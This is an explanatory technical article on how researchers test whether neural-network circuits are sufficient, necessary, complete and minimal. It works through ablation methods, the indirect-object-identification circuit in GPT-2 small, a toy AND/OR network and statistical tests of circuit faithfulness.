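# Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality of neural network circuits

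## Circuits, ablation and the four claims

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or picking the right name to end a sentence. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computation into steps a person can follow. Much of this work is on transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

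Saying that a circuit "produces" a behaviour can mean that the circuit is enough for the behaviour (sufficiency), that the behaviour needs the circuit (necessity), that the circuit is missing nothing relevant (completeness), or that nothing in it is superfluous (minimality). Different experiments bear on each claim, and a circuit can satisfy one and fail another.

### The model as a graph

A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Each token position has a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which runs through all the model's layers. Components read from this stream and add their output back into it. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP (feed-forward) layers transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with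 12 heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives this count as a typical starting point for a circuit study.

All components add to the same stream, so the output of one component can reach any later one, however many layers lie between them. The model M is therefore a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit C is a subgraph of M. Some papers specify it as a list of nodes and others as a list of edges.

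The number of nodes depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with between 234 and 1,188 components when they counted heads and MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted the individual neurons inside the MLPs. A researcher can also treat the same head at two token positions as two nodes, because it may play a different role at each. A component is therefore one unit of the chosen description, and any claim about a circuit depends on that choice.

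### Ablation

Researchers ablate a component to learn what it contributes. They replace its output with a value that lacks the task information, run the rest of the model, and see how the answer changes. Some papers call this "knockout" or "noising". Three replacement values are common.

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some reference set of inputs.
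- Resample ablation sets it to the output the component gave on another input, usually one that resembles the original but calls for a different answer.

Setting a component's output to zero is the simplest choice but a rather arbitrary one. Later components may rely on its average output as a constant offset, in which case zeroing it does damage unrelated to the task. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference set. If a head always outputs a name, and only the identity of the name changes, its average still indicates a name but no longer which one. However, the average may be a value the component never produces. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with outputs that lie around the edge of a circle, whose average falls in the empty centre. Resampling avoids this problem because it inserts only values the component produced on some input. Miller, Chughtai and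 Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the choice of ablation method can change a circuit's score considerably.

### The score F and two tests

Ablation turns a circuit into something one can run. Take an input X, ablate every component outside C, and call the resulting output C(X). Let f be some measure of how well that output solves the task. The behaviour score of the circuit is the average of f over the inputs of the task:

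F(C) = E[ f(C(X); X) ]

F(M) is the same average for the whole model with nothing ablated. Papers differ in the measure f. Li and Subramani use accuracy, and others use the gap between the model's scores for a right and a wrong answer.

Two experiments use this notation. The keep-only test ablates everything outside the circuit and compares F(C) with F(M). The removal test ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running and measures F(M \ C), where the backslash means "without". A researcher who believes in the circuit expects the keep-only test to preserve the behaviour and the removal test to destroy it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how four models represent animacy, uses both tests. It ranks the edges of each model by estimated importance, then either keeps only the top k edges or ablates those k edges in the full model.

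The removal test is not the keep-only test in reverse, because the two tests measure different parts of the network. The keep-only test measures the circuit with every other component disabled. The removal test measures all the other components with the circuit disabled, and those components may be able to perform the task by themselves. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, draw a related distinction between activations that suffice to restore a behaviour and activations the model needs to maintain it, and warn that neither property implies the other.

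### The Mary and John task

Most of the vocabulary for judging circuits comes from one example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Miller and colleagues called the resulting circuit the most studied in any language model.

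Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Their score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. A positive difference means that the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, which GPT-2 small does 99.3% of the time. Its average logit difference over 100,000 sentences is 3.56, so F(M) = 3.56 on this task. A difference of that size corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary".

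The logit difference doesn't change when both names' logits rise equally. It is therefore unaffected by a component that only establishes that some name should come next, and it isolates the choice between the two names.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences from the same templates as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names, so that no one is the obvious recipient. They did not average over the IOI sentences themselves because one name occurs twice in each, and the average would preserve the fact that a name repeats, which is the clue the model needs. They also averaged over each template separately, so that each position kept its grammatical role. Their ablation therefore removes information about which names occur and which of them repeats, but preserves the grammar. The circuit they describe is thus a circuit for choosing the name once a name is due.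 Miller and colleagues point out that anyone who also wants the mechanism that determines that a name is due should ablate with zeros.

### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 attention heads. They count each head separately at each token position, and the circuit includes 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. They found it by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of resampling that replaces a head's output only along the paths to a chosen target. They first identified the heads with the strongest direct effect on the logits, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input.

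The algorithm they attribute to the circuit identifies the names in the sentence, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They sort the heads into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Token at which they act |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" |
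| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token, "to" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last token |

The circuit detects the repeated name by two routes. In the first, duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, meaning that they draw information from it, and output its position. In the second, previous token heads record at the word "went" that the word before it was "John", and induction heads at the second "John" use this record to attend to "went". Elsewhere, induction heads continue repeated text by raising the score of B after A if B followed A earlier. In this circuit, according to Wang and colleagues, their output indicates where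 the first "John" is and that the name has occurred before. They did not work out how this happens, and they say that lack of time kept them from some of the checks they wanted on these two classes.

S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass the result on. They attend from the last token to the second "John" and write into the queries of the name mover heads, the part of a head's input that determines where it attends. This makes the name movers attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads write two signals, one for the name itself and one for its position, and the position signal has the larger effect. The name movers attend to the names in the sentence and copy them into the output, so they now copy mostly "Mary".

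The remaining two classes fit the three-step algorithm less well and cause most of the problems discussed later. Unlike name movers, negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid high loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong. Because these heads reduce the logit difference, a part of the model that omits them can score higher than F(M), the score of the whole model.

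Backup name movers are heads that start moving the name to the output when the regular name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating all three name movers at once and looking for the heads that then drove the answer. They kept eight, using a cut-off on effect size that they call arbitrary. Four of the eight closely resemble name movers, two attend to both names equally, and the other two each attend more to one occurrence of "John".

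The list contains no MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, embeddings and normalisation steps running in all their tests of the circuit, and ablated MLPs only in a side experiment. When they refer to the circuit by itself, they mean the 26 heads plus all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small.

### Four claims, three criteria

With C, M and F in hand, one can state the four claims briefly.

- Sufficiency is the claim that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.
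- Necessity is the claim that the behaviour fails without the circuit.
- Completeness is the claim that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, backups included.
- Minimality is the claim that the circuit contains nothing superfluous.

Necessity can be individual or joint. A component is individually necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and a circuit's components are jointly necessary if ablating all of them destroys it. Minimality also varies in strength. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grades it from circuits with at least one indispensable component up to circuits that no smaller circuit could replace.

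Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, which their circuit met to different degrees. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit matches the whole model in the keep-only test, measured by |F(M) − F(C)|. It is the usual evidence for sufficiency.

Their completeness criterion is stricter. It compares the scores of the circuit and the full model after ablating the same set K of circuit components in both. The gap |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is the incompleteness score, and it should be small for every K. If the model has a backup component that the circuit lacks, some choice of K should reveal it, because the backup will compensate for the ablation in the model but not in the circuit.

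In their version, a circuit C is minimal if, for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C such that ablating v noticeably changes the score once K has been removed. In symbols, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for at least one K. The definition lets K vary because some components have substitutes, and ablating such a component may have no visible effect until its substitutes are removed.

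This list omits necessity, which later papers such as Li and Subramani's treat as one of the two standard tests, alongside sufficiency, but the other criteria include forms of it. Wang and colleagues introduce minimality to check that each node is "actually necessary". This is a form of individual necessity, but they measure it inside a circuit that has already lost some of its parts, not inside the intact model. Joint necessity is the special case of completeness in which K is the entire circuit. The incompleteness score then becomes |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|, where F(∅) is the score with every head ablated. For that gap to be small, the model without its circuit must do about as badly as a model with no working heads, which is what the removal test measures. If K is empty, the incompleteness score reduces to |F(C) − F(M)|, which is faithfulness.

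## How backups and cooperation between components separate the claims

Two arrangements of components can make some of the four claims about a circuit true and others false. Some components work only in combination, so removing one disables the rest, while others can substitute for each other, so that removing one has no effect. A network with five parts can show both arrangements and is small enough to work out by hand.

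### A network with five parts

Each part, A1 to A5, is either on (1) or off (0), and the output is

(A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4)

The first half contributes 1 only when A1 and A2 are both on. The second half contributes 1 when at least one of A3 and A4 is on. A5 has no effect on the output. All five parts are on whenever the network does its task, so F(M) = 2. Ablating a part sets it to 0. This toy model comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), except for A5, which is added here as an example of an irrelevant part.

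The table scores six candidate circuits. The last two columns apply Wang and colleagues' criteria for completeness and minimality.

| Circuit C | Keep-only, F(C) | Removal, F(M \ C) | Sufficient | Jointly necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | no | no |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 2 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
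| A1 | 0 | 1 | no | no | no | no |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| all five | 2 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The circuit {A1, A2, A3} passes the keep-only test perfectly, but ablating these three parts still leaves a score of 1, because A4 still performs the second half. The incompleteness score shows that the circuit is missing something, since after ablating K = {A3} in both, the circuit scores 1 and the model scores 2. Anyone who ran only the keep-only test would miss this and report a full explanation of the behaviour.

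{A1, A3, A4} has the opposite profile. Ablating it takes the network's score to 0, because A2 can do nothing by itself, but the circuit alone scores only 1. It also fails the minimality criterion. A1 has no effect in this circuit without A2, so removing A1 never changes the circuit's score. However, ablating the set takes the network's score to 0 only if the set includes A1.

Only {A1, A2, A3, A4} can meet all four criteria, and whether it does depends on how minimality is defined. It is minimal under Wang and colleagues' definition, because ablating A3 has an effect once A4 is removed, and vice versa. Under a stricter definition, a minimal circuit can't contain a smaller sufficient circuit, so either A3 or A4 would have to be removed, but completeness requires both. Where a network has a full backup, no circuit can be both complete and strictly minimal.

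Necessity and sufficiency also separate in single parts. Ablating A1 alone lowers the score from 2 to 1, so A1 is individually necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because keeping only A1 gives 0. Keeping only A3 gives 1, the most its half of the network can contribute, so A3 is sufficient for that half. But it isn't individually necessary, because ablating it alone leaves the score at 2.

Now suppose a researcher ablates each part in turn and records losses of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A3, A4 and A5 all look superfluous, although only A5 is, and deleting all three would remove half the behaviour. The losses add up to F(M), which is 2, only because two errors cancel. The test counts the AND half twice, since removing A1 and A2 together lowers F by only 1, and it misses the OR half.

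Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this blind spot to the theory of causation behind such experiments. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, one event depends causally on another if it would have happened with the other and would not have happened without it. The second half of the output would still occur without A3, because A4 remains, and without A4, because A3 remains, so it depends on neither alone. This is called overdetermination. Lewis held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, a qualification that is lost when components are ablated one at a time.

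*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component in an intact network can have the same activation, the same derivative of the output and the same single-ablation effect, so a score built only from those three quantities cannot distinguish them. A3 and A5 are such a pair, provided the OR's output stops increasing once one of its inputs is on. They differ only after A4 is removed, when ablating A3 causes a drop of 1 and ablating A5 still has no effect.

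Gong and colleagues turn this into a method. They measure each component's ablation effect before and after removing a chosen set, then rank the components by how much the effect grew. With A4 as the chosen set, the effect of A3 grows from 0 to 1, while that of A1 stays at 1 and that of A5 stays at 0. In GPT-2 small, with the name movers as the chosen set, the ranking placed a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. The researcher must already know which components to remove. Otherwise, they have to try combinations, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

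### Noising and denoising

Ablation breaks part of a working network. An experiment can also repair part of a broken one, which identifies a different set of parts.

Noising and denoising both need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is similar but lacks the crucial information. In noising, also called resample ablation, the researcher overwrites some activations of the clean run with those from the corrupted run and checks which replacements break the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher overwrites some activations of the corrupted run with those from the clean run and checks which replacements restore the behaviour.

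In a corrupted run of the toy network with every part at 0, the score is 0. Noising starts from the clean run, where the score is 2, and denoising starts from the corrupted run.

| Parts patched | Score after noising (from 2) | Score after denoising (from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 alone, or A2 alone | 1 | 0 |
| A3 alone, or A4 alone | 2 | 1 |
| A5 alone | 2 | 0 |
| A1 and A2 together | 1 | 1 |
| A3 and A4 together | 1 | 1 |

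Noising identifies both inputs of the AND because corrupting either one switches the gate off while the other is still at its clean value. It identifies neither input of the OR, because the other input keeps the gate on. In denoising, the other input is corrupted. Restoring A1 leaves the AND off while A2 is still at 0, but restoring A3 switches the OR on. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same analysis with a three-part circuit and recommend choosing between noising and denoising accordingly. *Navigating by Old Maps*, a 2026 paper on how further training changes a model's circuits, describes the asymmetry in terms of starting states, with noising beginning with every gate input at 1 and denoising with every input at 0.

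In this network, noising a set of parts is the removal test and denoising a set is the keep-only test. Denoising is no longer equivalent to the keep-only test in deeper networks, because a denoised component takes its value from the clean run, and that value already includes the effects of all the earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when it detects the combination. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings are all necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, although the head is still corrupted.

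A keep-only test of that neuron would fail, because the neuron would have to compute its value from the ablated head's output. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit. Calling a component "sufficient" based on denoising is therefore a weaker claim than calling it sufficient based on a keep-only test.

How far the two directions disagree about a component is a measurable quantity. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

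interaction = F(clean) − F(component denoised) − F(component noised) + F(corrupted)

For A1 this is 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1. For A3 it is 2 − 1 − 2 + 0 = −1, and for A5 it is 2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 0. A positive value means the component contributes more when the rest of the network is working, and a negative value means it contributes less.

Real heads show both signs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts through GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring name mover 9.9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect, so it behaves like A3. The nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads behave like A1. All of them rank among the top 26 heads by noising, but only one does by denoising. A circuit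 built from the top 26 heads by denoising would therefore leave out nearly all of the heads that detect the repeated name.

The size of the disagreement also depends on the corrupted prompt. Across all the heads of GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, and 0.919 when it only swapped the two names. In GPT-2 medium, with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound that partly explains this. The interaction can be large only if the change of prompt alters both the component's activity and the activity that bypasses it. Noising and denoising can therefore agree on a pair of very similar prompts even if the network has backups.

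### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues base a general account of circuits on these patterns. They distinguish three types of gate for a component that receives input (the receiver) and the edges that lead into it from earlier components.

- In an AND gate, the receiver works only if all its inputs are present.
- In an OR gate, the receiver works if at least one input is present.
- In an ADDER gate, each input makes its own contribution and the contributions add up.

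The toy network contains one of each, because its two halves meet in an ADDER. Corrupting either half lowers the score by 1 and restoring either half raises it by 1, so the ADDER can be found by either method.

Their first corollary is that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. Most automatic search methods use noising, so they have trouble with OR gates. Which parts of an OR gate they find depends on how they search.

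ACDC, a greedy algorithm, tries removing each edge in turn and permanently discards it if the output hardly changes. In the toy network, it might try A3 first and discard it. Removing A4 would then lower the score because its backup is gone, so ACDC would keep A4. If it had tried A4 first, it would have kept A3. EdgePruning, which learns a mask over all edges at once, also keeps one of the two, because the circuit needs one to match the model and a penalty on size removes the other. Which one it keeps depends on the mask's starting values. EAP (edge attribution patching) estimates each edge's effect from gradients with all other edges active, and it misses both A3 and A4.

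Chen and colleagues checked this reasoning on a hand-built one-layer transformer with two heads, each of which outputs 1. If x is the sum of the two outputs, ReLU(x − 1) acts as an AND and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) acts as an OR, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The OR function has zero gradient at x = 2, so a gradient method detects neither head. All three methods behaved as predicted, and running them in the denoising direction reversed the results for AND and OR.

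The second corollary describes the smallest circuits that pass each test. A circuit that scores as high as possible in the keep-only test must include every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. A circuit that does the most damage in the removal test must include every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate. Chen and colleagues use the removal test as their measure of completeness. For the toy network, these circuits are in the first two rows of the first table, and each omits a part that the network uses. {A1, A2, A3} is a smallest circuit that scores 2 alone, and {A1, A3, A4} is a smallest circuit whose removal takes the network to 0.

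They address this by running both directions and combining the results. Under the noising objective, the circuit should reproduce the clean output when everything outside it is corrupted. Under the denoising objective, corrupting the circuit while leaving everything else clean should reproduce the corrupted output. The combined method minimises the sum of the two mismatches for a given number of edges, so in effect it looks for a circuit that passes both the keep-only test and the removal test. It takes little more computation than a single search and avoids testing combinations of edges.

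Chen and colleagues also compare the two searches to classify edges, labeling an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. By their analysis, however, a greedy noising search keeps one edge of each OR gate. Denoising finds that edge too, so the rule seems to mislabel it as ADDER. The labels also depend on the searches returning circuits of similar size. If the denoising circuit is much smaller, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues found that giving both circuits the same number of edges kept this error acceptable, and they did so throughout.

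### The gates in GPT-2 small

On the IOI task, Chen and colleagues tested the labels by removing one or two edges of the same type from a receiver, 30 times for each receiver. They measured the damage in KL divergence, which expresses how much two probability distributions differ. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect.

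The OR result follows almost directly from the labelling, since an edge usually gets the OR label because removing it alone had little effect. The other two comparisons are better evidence, because the labelling doesn't determine what effect a second removal will have.

They then removed whole circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges from the model, on IOI and two other tasks. In one, the model must give a plausible end year for a war that began in 1517, and in the other it must complete "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". Removing a combined circuit hurt performance noticeably more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was widest for EAP, which by their account finds no OR edges in the noising direction. The combined method optimises for something very like this test, so its success shows that it works as designed but is weak evidence that the gates are real.

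If a search keeps one edge of each OR gate more or less by chance, searching again should produce a different circuit. As a less direct test, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. In every setting, noising circuits differed from one another more than combined circuits did. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs of noising circuits differed by about 22 more edges with ACDC, 5 more with EAP and 90 more with EdgePruning.

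That ordering fits the theory, because EAP does not choose between OR edges. But the EdgePruning figure, the largest, could also be explained by averaging. EdgePruning's combined mask is the average of two separately trained masks, and averaging tends to reduce random variation whether or not the network contains OR gates.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same kind of instability in other models. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of open language models, for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text. They drew the tokens from different frequency bands in the training data and repeated each search three times. The circuits had different edges, but a circuit from one band generally worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the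 circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues attribute the differences to redundant pathways that a greedy search has to select from. The toy network has two such interchangeable circuits, {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4}.

The gate types also fit what the heads do. Chen and colleagues matched the gates that ACDC found on IOI to the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had described. OR edges mostly joined a receiver to several heads of the same class. For example, an S-inhibition head received input from several induction heads. AND edges mostly came from different classes. The induction heads needed input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads, and the name movers needed input from both S-inhibition and induction heads. ADDER edges often came from MLPs and combined early layers with late ones, and the three name movers fed the final output through an ADDER. We would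 expect this pattern if OR gates join interchangeable heads and AND gates join the steps of a procedure, but the evidence comes from one algorithm and one task.

The share of OR gates in a network is harder to determine. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three types of edge, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges, so the proportions depend on the method at least as much as on the model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports a direct search for backups. Its researchers deleted the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness, ran the same search on what was left, and found no strong compact circuit to replace it. They add that their search could have missed a backup spread over many more edges.

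### Where the gates stop fitting

Chen and colleagues hold that any circuit is a combination of the three gates, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements on pairs of heads suggest otherwise. They tested how ablating one head changes the noising effect of another. In the toy network, ablating A2 reduces the effect of A1 from 1 to 0, and ablating A4 increases the effect of A3 from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 small, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that feeds it follow the first pattern, as one would expect of an AND.

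The negative name movers follow neither pattern. Ablating head 10.7 improves the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 after S-inhibition head 8.6 has been ablated. About half of the harm from head 10.7 therefore depends on head 8.6 working. Ablating every head outside the 26-head circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed. A network of helpful parts joined by AND, OR and addition cannot produce this change of sign, because removing a part never improves its score.

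Chen and colleagues acknowledge a different limit. Their combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than noising circuits, so they find it hard to show that the new circuits are better. EAP is the exception because its noising circuits did much worse than its combined ones. For the other methods, their second corollary predicts the tie, because one edge from each OR gate is enough for the full score in the keep-only test, just as {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A3, A4} both score 2. A researcher who looks only at faithfulness will therefore see no benefit from including the backup.

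The difference matters when changing a model, because removing one input edge switches off an AND gate, while switching off an OR gate requires removing all of them. *CLUE* (2025) applies the gates to unlearning, the attempt to make a model lose some knowledge while keeping the rest. It treats ADDER gates cautiously, as OR gates in the circuit for the knowledge to be forgotten, so that every input is disabled, and as AND gates in the circuit for the knowledge to be retained, so that every input is preserved.

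## Sufficiency: the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour

Researchers usually judge whether a circuit is sufficient by its faithfulness in the keep-only test. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so a claim of sufficiency depends on how close a match to the full model they accept.

### Measuring the match

Wang and colleagues' measure, |F(M) − F(C)|, is in the same units as the score. The circuit is meant to reproduce what the model does, including what it does badly, so the measure ignores the sign of the difference. A circuit that scores 1 above the model is as unfaithful as one that scores 1 below it.

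A gap in logits is hard to compare between tasks, so many papers normalise it. The simplest way is to divide F(C) by F(M). This treats a score of zero as the result of doing nothing, which suits the logit difference, where zero means no preference between the two names. It suits accuracy less well, because a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time. A more general form subtracts the score of the empty circuit, F(∅), from both:

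normalised faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A normalised score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. If a model is right 90% of the time, its circuit 70% and the fully ablated model 50%, the simple ratio is 0.78 but the normalised score is only 0.5. The normalised score can exceed 1, if the circuit outperforms the model, or fall below 0.

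On the IOI task, the full model's logit difference was 3.56. The 26-head circuit alone reached about 3.10, a gap of 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the full model's value. In odds, the circuit favours "Mary" by about 22 to 1 and the full model by about 35 to 1.

Wang and colleagues set no threshold for sufficiency. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give 80% or more as the usual target, and the study of animacy described earlier used 85%. The choice of threshold can change whether one model's sufficient circuit is smaller than another's. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the IOI circuits of a model with standard training and one with adversarial training, adding edges in order of estimated importance. Both models reach 85% at the same number of edges, at least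 on the coarse grid of sizes tested. Above 85%, the adversarially trained model's faithfulness keeps rising steeply as edges are added, while the standard model's levels off, so the standard model needs a much larger circuit to get close to full faithfulness.

### A smaller circuit with a closer match

Wang and colleagues also scored a "naive" circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two of the induction heads and two of the duplicate token heads. It omits all eight backup name movers and both negative name movers. Its gap was only 0.1, less than 3% of the full model's score, so with half as many heads it matched the model more closely than the whole circuit did.

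Faithfulness therefore doesn't measure how many of the model's parts a researcher has found. The naive circuit matches the model's score even though it lacks 13 heads for which Wang and colleagues had separate evidence. The missing backups are less surprising, because they do little of the name movers' work until the name movers are ablated. But the naive circuit also omits the negative name movers, which have some of the strongest direct effects on the answer in the intact model. Only a test for completeness separated the two circuits.

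Wang and colleagues don't explain why the smaller circuit came closer. The roles of the heads suggest that two omissions may cancel out. Leaving out helpful heads lowers the circuit's score, and leaving out the negative name movers raises it. The 26-head circuit includes the negative heads but omits whatever small contributions the rest of the model makes, so it falls short. Scoring the naive circuit with only the two negative heads added would test this explanation.

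Errors can also cancel between inputs, because F is an average. If a circuit scores 2 above the model on half of the sentences and 2 below it on the other half, the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is zero, even though the circuit differs from the model on every sentence. Averaging the squared differences over sentences avoids this cancellation and gives 4.

### Comparison with the model and with random circuits

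A gap of 0.46 is hard to judge without knowing what gap another part of the model would have. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supply such reference points for six published circuits. Two are synthetic. They come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so the true circuit is known. Researchers found the other four by experiment:

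- the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small;
- a greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, for giving a war a plausible end year;
- an induction circuit, for continuing repeated text, in a two-layer transformer without MLPs;
- a docstring circuit, for predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, in a four-layer transformer without MLPs.

Shi and colleagues describe each circuit as a set of edges. They use zero ablation for the induction circuit. For the other three, they ablate an edge by replacing its value with the one it has on a similar prompt with the key words changed. Their IOI scores therefore come from a different keep-only test than the 87% figure.

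Their equivalence test compares the circuit with the model one input at a time and counts how often the circuit scores higher. If the two were equivalent, each should win about half the time. The null hypothesis, which the test retains unless the data contradict it, is

|P(circuit scores higher than model) − 1/2| < 0.1

so a circuit passes if the data are compatible with a winning share between 40% and 60%.

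Their sufficiency test checks whether the candidate circuit is unusually faithful compared with random circuits from the same model. They build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it has a chosen number of edges, and they draw 100 at each size. They measure faithfulness as the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so errors on different inputs can't cancel. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is more faithful than a random circuit with a probability of at most 0.9, and the significance level is 0.05. With 100 random circuits, the candidate must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass.

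| Circuit | Share of inputs on which it beats the model | Size of the random circuits it beats, as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.24 | 90% |
| Greater-than | 0.07 | 90% |
| Docstring | 0.10 | 30% |
| Induction | 0.03 | 30% |

None of these four circuits passes the equivalence test. The synthetic circuits perform identically to their models by design, so there are no wins to count, and Shi and colleagues treat them as passing. According to the caption of their summary table, a tick marks a rejected null hypothesis. But in the text, a circuit passes this test when the null hypothesis is retained, so the ticks must mark passes.

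The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse than the full model, but not by how much. A circuit that fell a negligible 0.01 short on every sentence would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. The failures therefore show that the circuits are consistently worse than their models, which is to be expected after removing so much. They do not show that the circuits reproduce little of the behaviour. The test also takes equivalence as its null hypothesis, so a bad circuit could pass for lack of data. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often this would happen. This limitation does not affect the four failures.

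In the sufficiency test, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size still lacks a tenth of the edges, and some of those are likely to matter. If a random circuit kept each edge independently with a probability of 90%, its chance of containing all of a given 50-edge circuit would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. Shi and colleagues use the same reasoning as a check. If the behaviour depends on the candidate circuit, a random circuit should be as faithful as the candidate about as often as it contains the candidate. They plotted both quantities against the size of the random circuit and found that the curves roughly mirrored each other, as expected, with a better fit for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit.

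For the same reason, the 30% figures aren't necessarily worse results than the 90% ones. The docstring and induction circuits are small circuits in toy models, and a random circuit is more likely to include all of a small circuit by chance. In all four cases, the test supports the claim that the circuit does much better than an arbitrary part of the network would. The IOI circuit can satisfy that claim at the 90% level and still do worse than the full model on about three inputs in four.

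### What is left running

A keep-only test ablates everything outside the circuit, so researchers have to decide which components count as outside. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the MLPs intact. In preliminary experiments, GPT-2 small still did the task well after they ablated any single MLP other than the first, but it could not do the task at all after they ablated every MLP beyond the first. The 87% is therefore the score of the 26 heads and the MLPs together. A researcher who also ablated the MLPs would presumably find the 26 heads insufficient.

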